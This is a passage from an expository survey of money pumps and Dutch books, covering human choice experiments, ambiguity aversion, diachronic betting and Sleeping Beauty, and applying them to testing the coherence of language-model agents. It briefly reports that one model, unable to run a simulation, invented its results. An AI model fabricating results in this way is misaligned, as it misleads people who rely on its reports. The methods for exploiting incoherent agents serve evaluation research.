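The same people did show the common ratio effect when answering hypothetical questions. About 53% preferred an 80% chance of £12 to a sure £8, but 88% preferred a 4% chance of £12 to a 5% chance of £8. When asked to explain their real choice, only four of the 144 mentioned anything that had happened earlier. The result is good evidence against a large effect of history, although with groups of about 50 the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

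Each person in this experiment made only one decision for money. Someone who makes several faces one larger decision tree, and analysing their choices would require assuming the principles under test. This precaution costs much less with a language model than with people, because the tester can start a fresh run for every problem.

Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, asked 40 students to bid for the right to play equivalent problems. The average bid for one problem was £4.51 if the player could decide after the chance event, but £2.42 if the player had to commit beforehand. People who foresaw that they would change their minds should have valued the chance to commit. However, the size of the bids is a reason for caution. In another set, students bid an average of £7.77 for a problem whose better option had an expected payout of £2.40, so some may have misunderstood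 the auction or enjoyed winning it.

It is hard to find out what people plan. If an experimenter asks, people have no incentive to answer truthfully, and the question may give them the idea of planning. If the experimenter holds them to their answer, it becomes a commitment, which changes the problem they face. Hey and Lotito tried to avoid these difficulties by combining choices with bids in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (working paper 2007, journal article 2009).

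In one of their problems, students could take a 25% chance of £31, with £1 otherwise. Or they could go on to a chance event that gave them a 25% chance of choosing between £30 and an 80% chance of £50, with nothing otherwise. Someone who went on intending to gamble, but then took the £30, would end up £1 worse off than with the first option, whatever happened.

Hey and Lotito fitted models of the choice rules to each student's 12 decisions and 12 bids. They classified 25 of the 50 students as naive, 20 as resolute and only 5 as sophisticated, their word for agents that foresee their later choices and allow for them. Of the 28 students whose preferences clearly violated expected utility theory, they classified 15 as naive, 12 as resolute and 1 as sophisticated.

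Some of these labels are only weakly supported. For one student they classify as naive, the fits they report imply probabilities of about 34% for naive, 33% for resolute and 33% for sophisticated. Georgalos (2016) studied investment choices with unknown odds and found nearly the opposite. Most subjects who were sensitive to the odds being unknown were sophisticated, and few were naive or resolute. People's choice rules may therefore depend heavily on the task, and a tester should not assume that an AI agent uses the same rule in every task.

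The choice of prizes and probabilities also matters, because a pump that fails with one set may work with another. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, re-examined 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that the effect depends systematically on the experimental design. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, found a systematic preference that random error could not explain, so the effect does not seem to be mere noise. In *When Allais meets Ulysses*, violations of both dynamic consistency and reduction varied with the level of the probabilities.

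### When the odds are unknown

Some agents care whether they know the odds. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, describe a patient choosing among a well-studied procedure with a 50% chance of success and two new ones. Nobody knows how likely each new procedure is to work, but exactly one of them would work. A patient who prefers the studied procedure to each of the new ones is ambiguity-averse. No probabilities fit this preference, because if one new procedure has less than a 50% chance, the other has more.

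The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1988 that such preferences lead to bad sequences of choices. His argument combines unknown odds with lotteries whose odds are known. If a fair coin decides between the patient's two new procedures, the chance of a cure is exactly 50%, whichever of them works, so the patient may like the coin toss as much as the studied procedure. But once the coin has landed, the patient faces one particular new procedure with unknown odds, and would pay $20 to switch to the studied one. Foreseeing this, the patient would pay $10 before the toss to prevent the offer to switch, and so pays for a coin toss that was available for free.

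One reply is that foresight prevents the loss. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who criticise ambiguity aversion, built an example in which a naive agent's choices leave it worse off whatever happens, but they accept that an agent with foresight avoids this. This reply doesn't help in the patient's case, because foresight makes the patient pay. A better reply is to deny that the coin removes the ambiguity. Seidenfeld's argument also depends on a strong form of backward induction, in which agents expect to choose rationally even after a mistake.

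Elga and Gustafsson avoid both assumptions. Suppose an agent prefers a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads to one that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black. Likewise, it prefers a ticket on tails to one on black. The agent holds the heads ticket and has a $1 debt. The exploiter offers to go away for another $1. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will reveal whether the coin and the ball "match" (heads with red, or tails with black), and then offer to swap the heads ticket and the debt for the red ticket with no debt.

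If they match, the heads and red tickets pay in the same cases, so the agent would swap to get rid of the debt. If they do not match, the red ticket pays exactly when the coin landed tails, and an agent that still has no reason to favour either side of the coin would swap again. So an agent that refuses to pay ends up with the red ticket. It will therefore pay if it prefers the heads ticket, even with $2 less, to the red one. An agent that favours one side of the coin after hearing "no match" may escape this pump, but Elga and Gustafsson prove that the same pump then works on it with either these tickets or the ones on tails and black.

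Their proof assumes that the agent ignores what its tickets would have paid in cases that new information rules out. A resolute agent need not accept this. It could plan to swap after a match and keep the heads ticket otherwise, which would be better than paying. The dispute is then again whether an agent may follow such a plan when the news arrives.

### Honest changes of mind

An agent can have a good reason to pay for a swap and then pay again to reverse it. Suppose it pays $10 to move a hotel booking from Rome to Oslo, learns that a storm is heading for Oslo, and pays $10 to move the booking back. It has its original booking and is $20 poorer, just like an agent exploited by a money pump. But it would have kept the Oslo booking if the forecast had been for good weather, so nobody could have counted on the second fee.

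Elga and Gustafsson's definition of an anticipated preference reversal captures the difference. Write $\succsim_E$ for the agent's preferences after learning that $E$ is true, and $\bar{E}$ for the case in which $E$ is false. The agent has a reversal if

$$X \succ Y, \qquad Y \succsim_E X \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y \succsim_{\bar{E}} X$$

In words, the agent prefers X now but knows that it will stop preferring X whatever it learns. The owner of the hotel booking does not meet this definition, because it would change its mind after only one of the two forecasts. The agent with the $3,000 ticket does, because it prefers the safe ticket if the event happens and has two worthless tickets if it does not. A tester should therefore run the sequence once for each possible piece of news. How far the agent should revise its probabilities in response is a separate question.

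An agent can also learn about its own tastes. If the professor took the assistant professorship for a term, hated it and paid to return, he would have gained some experience for his money. Delivering the outcomes only after the trading ends prevents such learning during the trades, as it did with the shirt tickets.

Tastes can also change without learning. Hey and Lotito recount an example from the economist Peter Hammond, in which someone most wants to try an addictive drug and then stop, and would rather abstain than become addicted. Once he has tried it, he prefers to continue. If he is naive, he becomes an addict; if he has foresight, he abstains; and if he is resolute, he tries the drug and stops. He can predict the change in his preferences, so one can fault him for ignoring it. That criticism does not apply if a developer gives an agent new instructions between two offers. Someone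 who trades with the agent before and after the change might profit even if the agent was consistent under each set of instructions.

To tell these cases apart, the tester needs to keep the model version, the instructions and any assigned role fixed throughout the sequence. Every payment should have a stated date or step, and the log should include everything the agent learns between offers, including the results of any searches it makes. The tester should also measure the agent's preferences in separate runs at each point where an offer will come. The tester can ask the agent for its plans in half the runs and compare its later choices with those in the other half. The tester can also offer to sell the agent a commitment that removes one of its later options. An agent that buys the commitment probably expects to misuse that option.

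### The claim-or-defer experiment

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave language models a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could wait or eat its marshmallow. Eating gave it a reward of 1 and ended the run, while waiting to the end gave it 2. The study included 84,540 runs across eight models, among them GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. All eight are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

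Bogdanov and colleagues report that 17.6% of all agents claimed early, and that 6.2% of all agents did so at the first step. (Their count of 14,025 early claims is 16.6% of all runs, so the higher figure is probably an average across conditions.) Telling the agent in the prompt that it was a child multiplied the odds of claiming at any given step by 8.65, compared with telling it that it was an adult. Telling it that it was a senior multiplied them by 5.60. Agents told that they craved marshmallows had about four times the odds of those told nothing about their tastes. Requiring the agent to question itself before acting raised the odds by 10%, and letting it see what other agents did had almost no effect.

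An agent can claim early and still be consistent. If it discounts rewards by 5% for each step of waiting, it values 2 marshmallows twenty steps away at about 0.72 of a marshmallow now, so it should take 1 immediately. An agent playing a child who craves marshmallows may also claim early because it is playing the part well, and Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles may have changed what the agents were trying to do.

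Neither steady discounting nor the extra weight on immediate rewards in the example of the two notes can explain claims in the middle of a run. An agent that would rather have 1 at step 12 than wait eight more steps for 2 should have claimed at step 1, when the wait was longer. The agents that claimed mid-run may have abandoned a plan, but nobody recorded one. The models' answers were also partly random, and a slip about once in every 150 steps would produce the average rate of later claims, although Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a distinct second rise in claims late in the run.

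Even an agent that abandons a plan only misses a gain; it pays nothing, and nobody profits from it. To turn the task into a money pump, a tester could give the agent 1 point at the start, charge 0.1 points to exchange it for 2 points at the end, and then offer at every later step to reverse the exchange for another 0.1. An agent that accepted both trades would finish with 0.8 points when it could have kept 1.

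## Bets placed before and after new information

The agent that moved its hotel booking to Oslo and back had a good reason each time, because the forecast had changed in between. But if an agent revises its probabilities badly when it hears news, an exploiter who knows in advance how it will revise them can profit by betting with it both before and after the news. This method builds on a simpler one in which the agent accepts all the bets at once. Researchers have studied the simpler method more closely in language models.

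### The largest guaranteed profit

De Finetti's theorem gives only a yes or no, since a finite set of stated probabilities either allows a Dutch book or fits some probability measure. To get a score, the largest profit that an exploiter could guarantee per dollar staked, the tester first lists every outcome that the events can tell apart. Let $p_i$ be the agent's probability for event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it does not. Let $b_i$ be the number of one-dollar tickets on event $i$ that the exploiter buys, with a negative number for tickets it sells. The score is

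$$\ell(p) \;=\; \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j\; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The exploiter picks the bets that earn the most in their worst outcome. Without the limit on total stakes, an exploiter with any guaranteed profit could increase it without limit by raising the stakes. Finding the best bets is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The program makes a number $t$ as large as possible while every outcome pays the exploiter at least $t$.

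Andrews and Sarkar illustrate this with an especially incoherent set of forecasts of a stock's next-day return. They measure the return, $z$, in units of its recent standard deviation.

| Event | Model's probability | Exploiter's bet |
|---|---|---|
| z is at least −1 and below 0 | 0.4000 | Buys one-third of a ticket |
| z is at least 0 and below 1 | 0.3833 | Buys one-third of a ticket |
| z is at least −1 and below 1 | 0.8167 | Sells one-third of a ticket |

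The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to the wide range's probability, 0.8167, but they add up to only 0.7833. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the exploiter keeps one-third of the 0.0334 gap, or 0.01113 per dollar staked.

The same number shows how far the answers are from being coherent. Raising both narrow probabilities by 0.01113 and lowering the wide one by 0.01113 makes them add up, and no smaller adjustment would. In general,

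$$\ell(p) \;=\; \min_{\pi}\; \max_i \; \Big|\sum_j M_{ij}\,\pi_j - p_i\Big|$$

where $\pi$ is a probability distribution over outcomes. To see why, imagine that the exploiter chooses bets and an opponent then chooses the outcome. By the minimax theorem, the exploiter does equally well if the opponent has to go first and announce a probability for each outcome. The exploiter would then stake everything on the event whose announced probability differs most from the agent's price. The opponent therefore announces the probabilities that keep this largest difference as small as possible.

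Forecasts can score zero and still be poor. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A low score may also mean only that the tester asked about too few events. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of logically related claims grows. Real tests therefore cover a limited set of events.

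### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-date pairs from the second half of 2025. Each prompt showed the previous 60 daily returns and usually left out the stock's name. The 14 events were the combinations of four ranges for the next day's return, and each event had its own session. The study collected 365,100 answers from models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

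Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, which had seemed particularly coherent in early trials. Even so, the guaranteed profit per dollar was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005 per dollar.

The models' average coherence scores differed about a hundredfold, while their Brier scores, which measure accuracy as the average squared gap between each forecast and what happened, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. These results make coherence a promising early sign of forecasting quality, since a tester can measure it before anyone knows the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar scored the coherence of forecasts for single days up to ten years ahead. However, the correlation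 comes from one forecasting task, and some of the models may have seen the relevant returns in training, which could distort their accuracy scores.

GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent on questions that linked two stocks or several days. Among sets of eight events, Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence in those whose events had to add up exactly, so the larger number of events does not fully explain the difference.

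They then changed how they asked GPT-OSS-120B about the same 14 events.

| Change to the question | Effect on the guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Show how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count past returns in each range, then use judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
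| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Usually higher, by up to about ten times |

Averaging helped little because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, so random variation does not explain most of this model's incoherence. The irrelevant remarks included mentions of coffee that morning and a phone battery at 70%. In one of the most damaging, the requester claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A remark like this could pull the model's answers towards 70% for both an event and its complement, which cannot both be that likely.

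The near-zero score for all 14 events together suggests that the model can make its probabilities add up when they are side by side. An exploiter who asks about one event per session would still profit.

### Errors that simple checks miss

In an earlier study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. All four gave incoherent answers, with errors similar to people's. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models, like people, pull their estimates towards the middle of the scale.

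Checking that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1 would not catch an agent that moves every probability one-fifth of the way towards 0.5. Such an agent turns 0.3 into 0.34 and 0.7 into 0.66, which still add up to 1. But suppose two events cannot both happen and each has a probability of 0.3. The agent gives 0.34 to each and 0.58 to "one or the other", although coherence requires the sum, 0.68. An exploiter can profit from that gap, but only if the tester's set of events includes all three.

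Dragonevskiy asked small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) the same questions in different formats. Their probabilities were close to coherent within one format, but an exploiter could guarantee a profit of up to $0.15 per dollar by betting across formats or against negated versions of a claim. Dragonevskiy traces part of the problem to training models to predict text. Suppose that half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and that each author writes in their own style 60% of the time and in the other's style 40% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 in one style and 0.4 in the other. Someone who can choose the style of the question can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true from the model for $0.40, sell it back for $0.60 and keep $0.20.

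Training the models against an exploiter cut its profit from negated claims by a factor of about 100, but in half the runs the answers became uninformative. Adding a calibration reward to the training objective fixed this in the small model. The 7-billion-parameter model had almost no measurable incoherence left, but it gave nearly full confidence to most of its answers. Training for coherence alone may therefore produce a model that is consistent because it is overconfident.

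### Selling a ticket and buying it back

Bets placed at different times can exploit an agent whose probabilities are coherent at every moment. The philosopher David Lewis devised the argument for this, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.5 to Y and 0.5 to Z, and will soon learn whether Z is true. The agent will raise its probability for Y to 0.8 if Z is true and lower it to 0.4 if Z is false.

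Before the news, the agent sells the exploiter a ticket that pays $1 if Y is true, and buys a side ticket that pays $0.40 if Z is true. After the news, the agent buys back the Y ticket. Each price is fair by the agent's probabilities at the time.

| What happens to the agent's money | If Z is true | If Z is false |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the Y ticket | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Buys the side ticket | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
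| Collects on the side ticket | +$0.40 | $0 |
| Buys the Y ticket back | −$0.80 | −$0.40 |
| **Total** | **−$0.10** | **−$0.10** |

The agent no longer owes anything on Y, so it does not matter whether Y is true. The side ticket makes the loss equal in both cases, because its $0.40 payout equals the difference between the two later prices. Talbott (2001), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a similar example with a sure loss of $0.02. That example is a diachronic Dutch book, meaning one spread over time, because the parties cannot place the last bet at the same time as the others.

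The agent loses because it expects its probability for Y to rise. The average of its two possible later values is 0.6, while its current value is 0.5. To avoid this loss, its current probability must equal the average of its possible later ones, weighted by how likely it thinks each piece of news is:

$$P(Y) \;=\; \sum_k P(E_k)\,P_k(Y)$$

Here the $E_k$ are the pieces of news the agent might receive, and $P_k(Y)$ is the probability it will give to Y after receiving $E_k$.

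The usual way to meet this condition is conditionalization. When the agent learns Z, it sets its new probability for each claim Y to its earlier conditional probability for Y given Z, which is $P(Y \text{ and } Z)/P(Z)$. The condition then holds for every claim.

An agent can be exploited even if its current probability for Y is the weighted average of its possible later ones. Suppose the agent gives 0.5 to Y, 0.5 to Z and 0.3 to both being true. Conditionalization would move Y to 0.6 if Z is true and 0.4 if not, but this agent will overreact, moving to 0.8 or 0.2. The average is still 0.5, so bets on Y alone cannot exploit it. But its probability that both are true is 0.3 now and will be 0.8 if Z is true and 0 if not, which averages 0.4. By betting on "Y and Z" instead of Y, the exploiter again gains $0.10 whatever happens. In *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, Hellman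 and Pintér (2024) prove that, for a finite number of outcomes, an agent is safe exactly when its whole current distribution is a weighted average of its possible later ones.

An agent with foresight can escape Lewis's bets as described. It foresees that if it sells the Y ticket for $0.50, it will later buy it back for an average of $0.60, so it does not sell. But the exploiter can adapt the upfront pump. Suppose the agent has already sold the ticket and so owes $1 if Y is true. The exploiter asks for $0.05 now in return for not offering to sell the ticket back after the news. The agent expects the debt to cost $0.50 on average, but expects to spend an average of $0.60 buying the ticket back if offered it. It therefore pays the $0.05, although it could have kept the same debt for free by refusing both offers. As in the earlier pumps, a resolute agent could plan to refuse the later offer.

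### How much the exploiter can take

Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculated the largest share of an agent's wealth that an exploiter can be sure of taking with bets around one update. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between the agent's current predictions and the average of its later ones. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. If the agent must always be able to pay out on every ticket it has sold, without counting tickets it holds that would offset them, the largest sure loss is

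$$\frac{D}{1+D}$$

In Lewis's example $D$ is 0.1, so the exploiter can take one-eleventh of the agent's wealth. An agent with $100 can sell and buy back about 91 tickets. It loses $0.10 on each and ends with about $91, just enough to cover the tickets it sold.

To compare procedures that change their predictions by very different amounts, Reason and colleagues also use an incoherence ratio, which is the square of the average change divided by the variance of the changes. In Lewis's example, the agent's probability for Y rises by 0.3 or falls by 0.1. The average change is 0.1, and each change is 0.2 away from that average, so the ratio is $0.1^2/0.2^2 = 0.25$. A coherent agent has a ratio of zero because its changes average to zero. An agent whose prediction moves by the same amount whatever it learns has an infinite ratio. Random noise in the updates lowers the ratio without reducing the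 sure loss, so a low value can be misleading for an agent whose answers vary from run to run.

The tester can estimate the ratio without any real news by drawing possible news from the model's own predictions, updating the model on it, recording how the prediction for the target changes, and then starting again from the original model. Repeating this many times also gives a sequential test of whether the model is coherent. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets each round that the next change will go in the same direction as the average so far. If the model is coherent, these bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the stake does reach 20, the tester can stop and conclude that the model is incoherent. Failing to reach 20 does not prove that the model is coherent, because the incoherence may be too small to detect in the rounds available.

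Reason and colleagues applied these methods to statistical models and neural networks built for prediction, not to chat models. Procedures that condition exactly had ratios indistinguishable from zero, and the test never rejected them. Accurate models were not necessarily coherent. TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables, made the best predictions on seven of eight datasets, but on every classification dataset its ratio was at least about ten times that of a less accurate method.

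Incoherence also changed decisions. The models chose which data to collect next using formulas for how much each choice would reduce their uncertainty. Two of these formulas always agree for a coherent model, but for eight approximate models they gave different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions. In a simpler experiment, one incoherent model chose worse data than random selection when it used one formula, but nearly matched exact conditioning when it used the other.

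The incoherence ratio tracked how much the formulas were distorted but did not predict the loss from a changed decision, which depended mainly on the model's accuracy. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, but a disagreement between the formulas led to a loss more than eight times as large for one as for the other. Reason and colleagues therefore treat incoherence as a warning and still recommend choosing models by their performance on new data.

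### What both sides must know

Lewis's exploiter has to know the agent's later prices before the news arrives, because those prices determine the size of the side ticket. Howson's *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with pointing out in 1967 that an agent with no fixed rule for updating is not open to this kind of Dutch book. If the agent adopts new coherent probabilities only after hearing the news, the exploiter can't work out the size of the side ticket in advance.

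A tester can learn how a language model updates its probabilities by copying the conversation, adding each possible piece of news to a different copy, and asking for the new probabilities. The tester should also show the agent the results, since otherwise the exploiter knows more about the agent's future prices than the agent does. Seeing them may lead the agent to change how it updates, so the tester should then collect the later prices again. If the answers vary from run to run, the exploiter can count on a profit only on average.

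The possible pieces of news must also form a partition, meaning that they do not overlap and the agent will learn exactly one of them. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, stresses that the theorems behind these arguments need substantial assumptions about which evidence might arrive. The Monty Hall problem shows why. A prize is behind one of three doors. The agent picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other doors and shows that it is empty. If the agent conditionalizes only on the fact that the prize is not behind the opened door, its probability for door 1 rises from one-third to one-half, whichever door the host opens. Before the host opens a door, an exploiter can pay the agent $2 for a ticket that pays $6 if the prize is behind door 1, then sell it back afterwards for $3.

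The agent has conditionalized, but "not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3" overlap, since both are true if the prize is behind door 1. The agent actually learned which door the host opened. If the host chooses at random when both other doors are empty, conditionalizing on which door he opened leaves the probability that the prize is behind door 1 at one-third, and the exploiter gains nothing. A tester who gives an agent new information should therefore tell it how that information was selected.

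Finally, the exploiter must not have any news that the agent lacks. The case of the dean who knew that a post was about to be abolished fails this condition.

### Sleeping Beauty's bets

An agent that forgets can suffer a sure loss without making a mistake or holding irrational beliefs. Someone who parked in row 5 this morning is certain of it, but may know that by evening they will be only 50% sure. They would pay $1 now for a ticket that pays $1 if the car is in row 5, then sell it tonight for $0.50, losing $0.50 for certain.

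The Sleeping Beauty problem shows that when an agent loses its memory, its bets may not indicate which belief is right. On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty that they will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. They will wake her on Monday and, only if the coin lands tails, erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. "Halfers" say that her probability for heads should then be one-half, and "thirders" say one-third.

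Christopher Hitchcock proposed a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $30 on tails and loses $30 on heads. At each waking, a halfer also accepts a bet that wins $20 on heads and loses $20 on tails. She ends up losing $10 either way, because on heads she loses $30 and wins $20, and on tails she wins $30 but loses $20 at each of two wakings. The exploiter does not need to know what day it is, because it offers the same bet every time she wakes.

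Briggs showed that the result also depends on how Beauty evaluates her bets. She might consider only the bet in front of her, or she might reason that she will make the same decision at any other waking, so that on tails she is choosing for both days. A halfer who reasons in the second way refuses Hitchcock's waking bet, because it would win $20 on heads but lose $40 in total on tails. But a thirder who reasons this way can be exploited. At each waking, she would accept a bet that loses $40 on heads and wins $10 on tails, since she gives tails a probability of two-thirds and expects to collect twice. Combined with a Sunday bet that wins $30 on heads and loses $30 on tails, this also costs her $10 however the coin lands.

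| Probability for heads on waking | How she evaluates a bet | Can an exploiter guarantee a profit in this way? |
|---|---|---|
| One-half | By itself | Yes |
| One-half | Together with the bet at any other waking | No |
| One-third | By itself | No |
| One-third | Together with the bet at any other waking | Yes |

A thirder knows on Sunday that her probability for heads will fall from one-half to one-third, which violates the condition behind Lewis's argument. She is still safe from exploitation if she considers each bet by itself. An exploiter could sell her a ticket that pays $1 on heads for $0.50 on Sunday and buy it back for $0.33 when she wakes. But on tails, the exploiter has to make the same offer on both days and pays $0.33 for a second worthless ticket. A halfer who considers each bet by itself meets the condition but still loses.

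Milano's *Bayesian Beauty* (2020) argues that a standard Bayesian model can represent the Sleeping Beauty problem correctly, and that the thirder's answer then satisfies the usual principles of rationality. Milano also thinks that the Dutch books against halfers do not refute them. Conitzer's *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (2015) describes a variant that exploits both halfers and thirders, provided they treat their present choice as evidence about their choices at other wakings, even those where they would have different but symmetrical information.

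A tester therefore cannot infer from a sure loss that a forgetful agent has the wrong probabilities. The loss may instead come from how the agent evaluates its bets, or from the forgetting itself.

### Whether a loss over time reveals a fault

The philosopher David Christensen questioned whether an agent must be irrational if its bets at different times add up to a certain loss, even when it forgets nothing. Suppose two people share a bank account, and one thinks the probability of rain is 0.4 while the other thinks it is 0.6. An exploiter can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains from the first for $0.40 and sell it to the second for $0.60. The couple loses $0.20 whether or not it rains, but this does not show that either of them is irrational. Christensen asks why an agent today and the same agent tomorrow should have to agree any more than the couple does.

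The best reply is that an agent already has its plan for updating before any news arrives. Pettigrew's *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) distinguishes three readings of the rule, which may govern how an agent actually updates, is disposed to update, or plans to update. On the last reading, Lewis's agent has a fault even before the news, because it values a ticket on Y at $0.50 but endorses a plan under which it would pay an average of $0.60 for it. The couple is different because neither partner endorses the other's probabilities.

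This reply covers only changes that the agent endorses. An agent that expects to forget something, or expects a drug to make it overconfident, predicts its later probabilities without approving of them. This is why many philosophers reject the Reflection Principle, which roughly requires an agent to defer to the probabilities it expects to have later. There is also a Dutch book argument for the principle. Briggs proposed a test to separate good Dutch book arguments of this kind from bad ones, which would accept the argument for conditionalization and reject the one for Reflection. Mahtani replies in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* that the test is too strict and wrongly faults some cases of self-doubt. If Mahtani is right, supporters of the argument for conditionalization need another reason to accept it while rejecting the one for Reflection.

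A tester can draw some of these distinctions by asking the agent, before the news arrives, what probabilities it should adopt for each possible piece of news, then comparing those with the probabilities it gives afterward. If the planned probabilities already allow a sure loss, the agent's present attitudes conflict. If the plan is sound but the agent departs from it, the problem lies in carrying it out. An agent that warns the tester it expects to depart from its plan may have accurate beliefs about its own weaknesses.

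### How language models revise their probabilities

*From Prompts to Posteriors* tests whether models' probabilities are consistent with each other and how well the models update them. Its Dutch-book tests used 30 scenarios about future events and three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Ten scenarios tested whether a model gave two wordings of the same event the same probability, and ten tested whether probabilities that should add up to a fixed total did so. The other ten tested whether a model gave any event a lower probability than another event that implies it.

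When each question had its own chat, an exploiter could have made a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions in a scenario came in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. These figures measure how often a Dutch book existed, not how much an exploiter could have made from it. All the bets were simultaneous, so they could not show whether a model updates badly on new information.

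The study measured updating by comparing the models' probabilities with those that Bayes' rule requires. In a game of 20 Questions about animals, it derived the correct probabilities from the model's own judgments of how well each animal fitted each reply. In a second task, ProteinWorld, the model had to identify an invented protein from experimental results, and the prompt gave all the probabilities the model needed.

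Models that answered without reasoning first did badly at both. In one ProteinWorld example, Gemma gave the most likely protein a probability of 0.643 without reasoning and the correct value, 0.967, with reasoning. In 20 Questions, Gemma with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Harder versions of ProteinWorld have no exact formula for the answer. Gemini identified simulation as the right method, but it had no way to run one, so it made up the results. It gave one protein a probability of 0.847 when the correct value was about 0.261. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and got 0.266. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it gave a probability of zero to that protein and to another that could still have been the answer. An agent with such probabilities would give away a ticket on either protein, which could cost it money but never earn it any.

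A wrong probability after an experiment doesn't guarantee a loss by itself, because the exploiter also needs a bet from before the experiment. ProteinWorld would suit this test because some of its experiments have only two possible results, which form a clean partition. The tester could ask the agent to price bets on a protein, on the result, and on both together. The tester could then add each result to a copy of the conversation to get the later prices, show the agent those prices, and offer Lewis's three bets in the original conversation. The joint bets matter most, because errors after the two results could cancel out in the price of the bet on the protein alone.

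## Memory, separate sessions and which system is being tested

A language model carries nothing forward except text, so a tester can copy a conversation and add different news to each copy. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how a model generates text. The text so far determines the model's internal state, which determines a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

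Shkolnikov illustrates this with a guessing game. The user asks the model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later the user asks for the number, and the model answers "7". Suppose the software always picks the highest-scoring token until that last question, then picks at random in proportion to the scores. All runs are identical until the last question, but the model may answer "7" in one run and "4" in another. So it can't have chosen 7 at the start of one and 4 at the start of the other.

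The same is true of plans. Suppose an agent reads a decision tree, replies "ready" and starts trading. If its internal state contains a plan at that point, the same text would produce the same plan in every run. If the agent picks one of several plans at random, that plan will last only if the agent writes it down.

What the agent has to go on at the next offer depends on the software around the model.

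- In a fresh session, it has only what the new prompt tells it.
- In a continuing session, it has the transcript, although some software shortens long transcripts or removes the model's earlier reasoning.
- In an agent system with notes or stored memory, it has whatever the system saved earlier and has now retrieved.

In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) point out that chat products seem continuous only because they feed the earlier conversation back to the model or keep a separate memory.

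### Whose loss it is

Suppose the dean makes his three offers to three sessions of the same model. One session swaps contract A for C, a second swaps C for B, and a third swaps B for A, each for $20. If all three sessions manage one professor's affairs, the professor has paid $60 to end up with the contract he started with. If each session works for a different professor, each professor has paid $20 for a contract that the session ranked above the old one, and none of them has paid for a contract they could have kept for free.

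A loss pieced together from separate sessions counts against a single agent only if the sessions share both holdings and interests. Even with a shared account, the three sessions don't share interests if one professor's family has told one session to pursue rank and another to pursue salary. Their loss then shows poor coordination between people who want different things, like the loss of the couple with a joint bank account and different views about rain. The same condition applies to the profits that Andrews and Sarkar calculated from separate sessions.

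In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) deliberately used separate sessions, because stating a belief can influence what people do next. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one context and for a decision about the same patient in another. The decisions helped to predict the true diagnosis even once the stated probability was known, so they reflected information that the stated probabilities left out, though the gap was small for the strongest models. This design is good for comparing a model's general tendencies, but it can't show whether an agent that remembers stating a probability would act against it.

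### Goldstein's argument

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that if a model's separate sessions lose their owner money, better training will never fix the problem, because a system that predicts the next word is bound to be exploitable.

His argument about beliefs is easier to follow. Suppose a model is unsure which of three forecasts for a football match is right.

| | Weight | Home win | Draw | Home win or draw |
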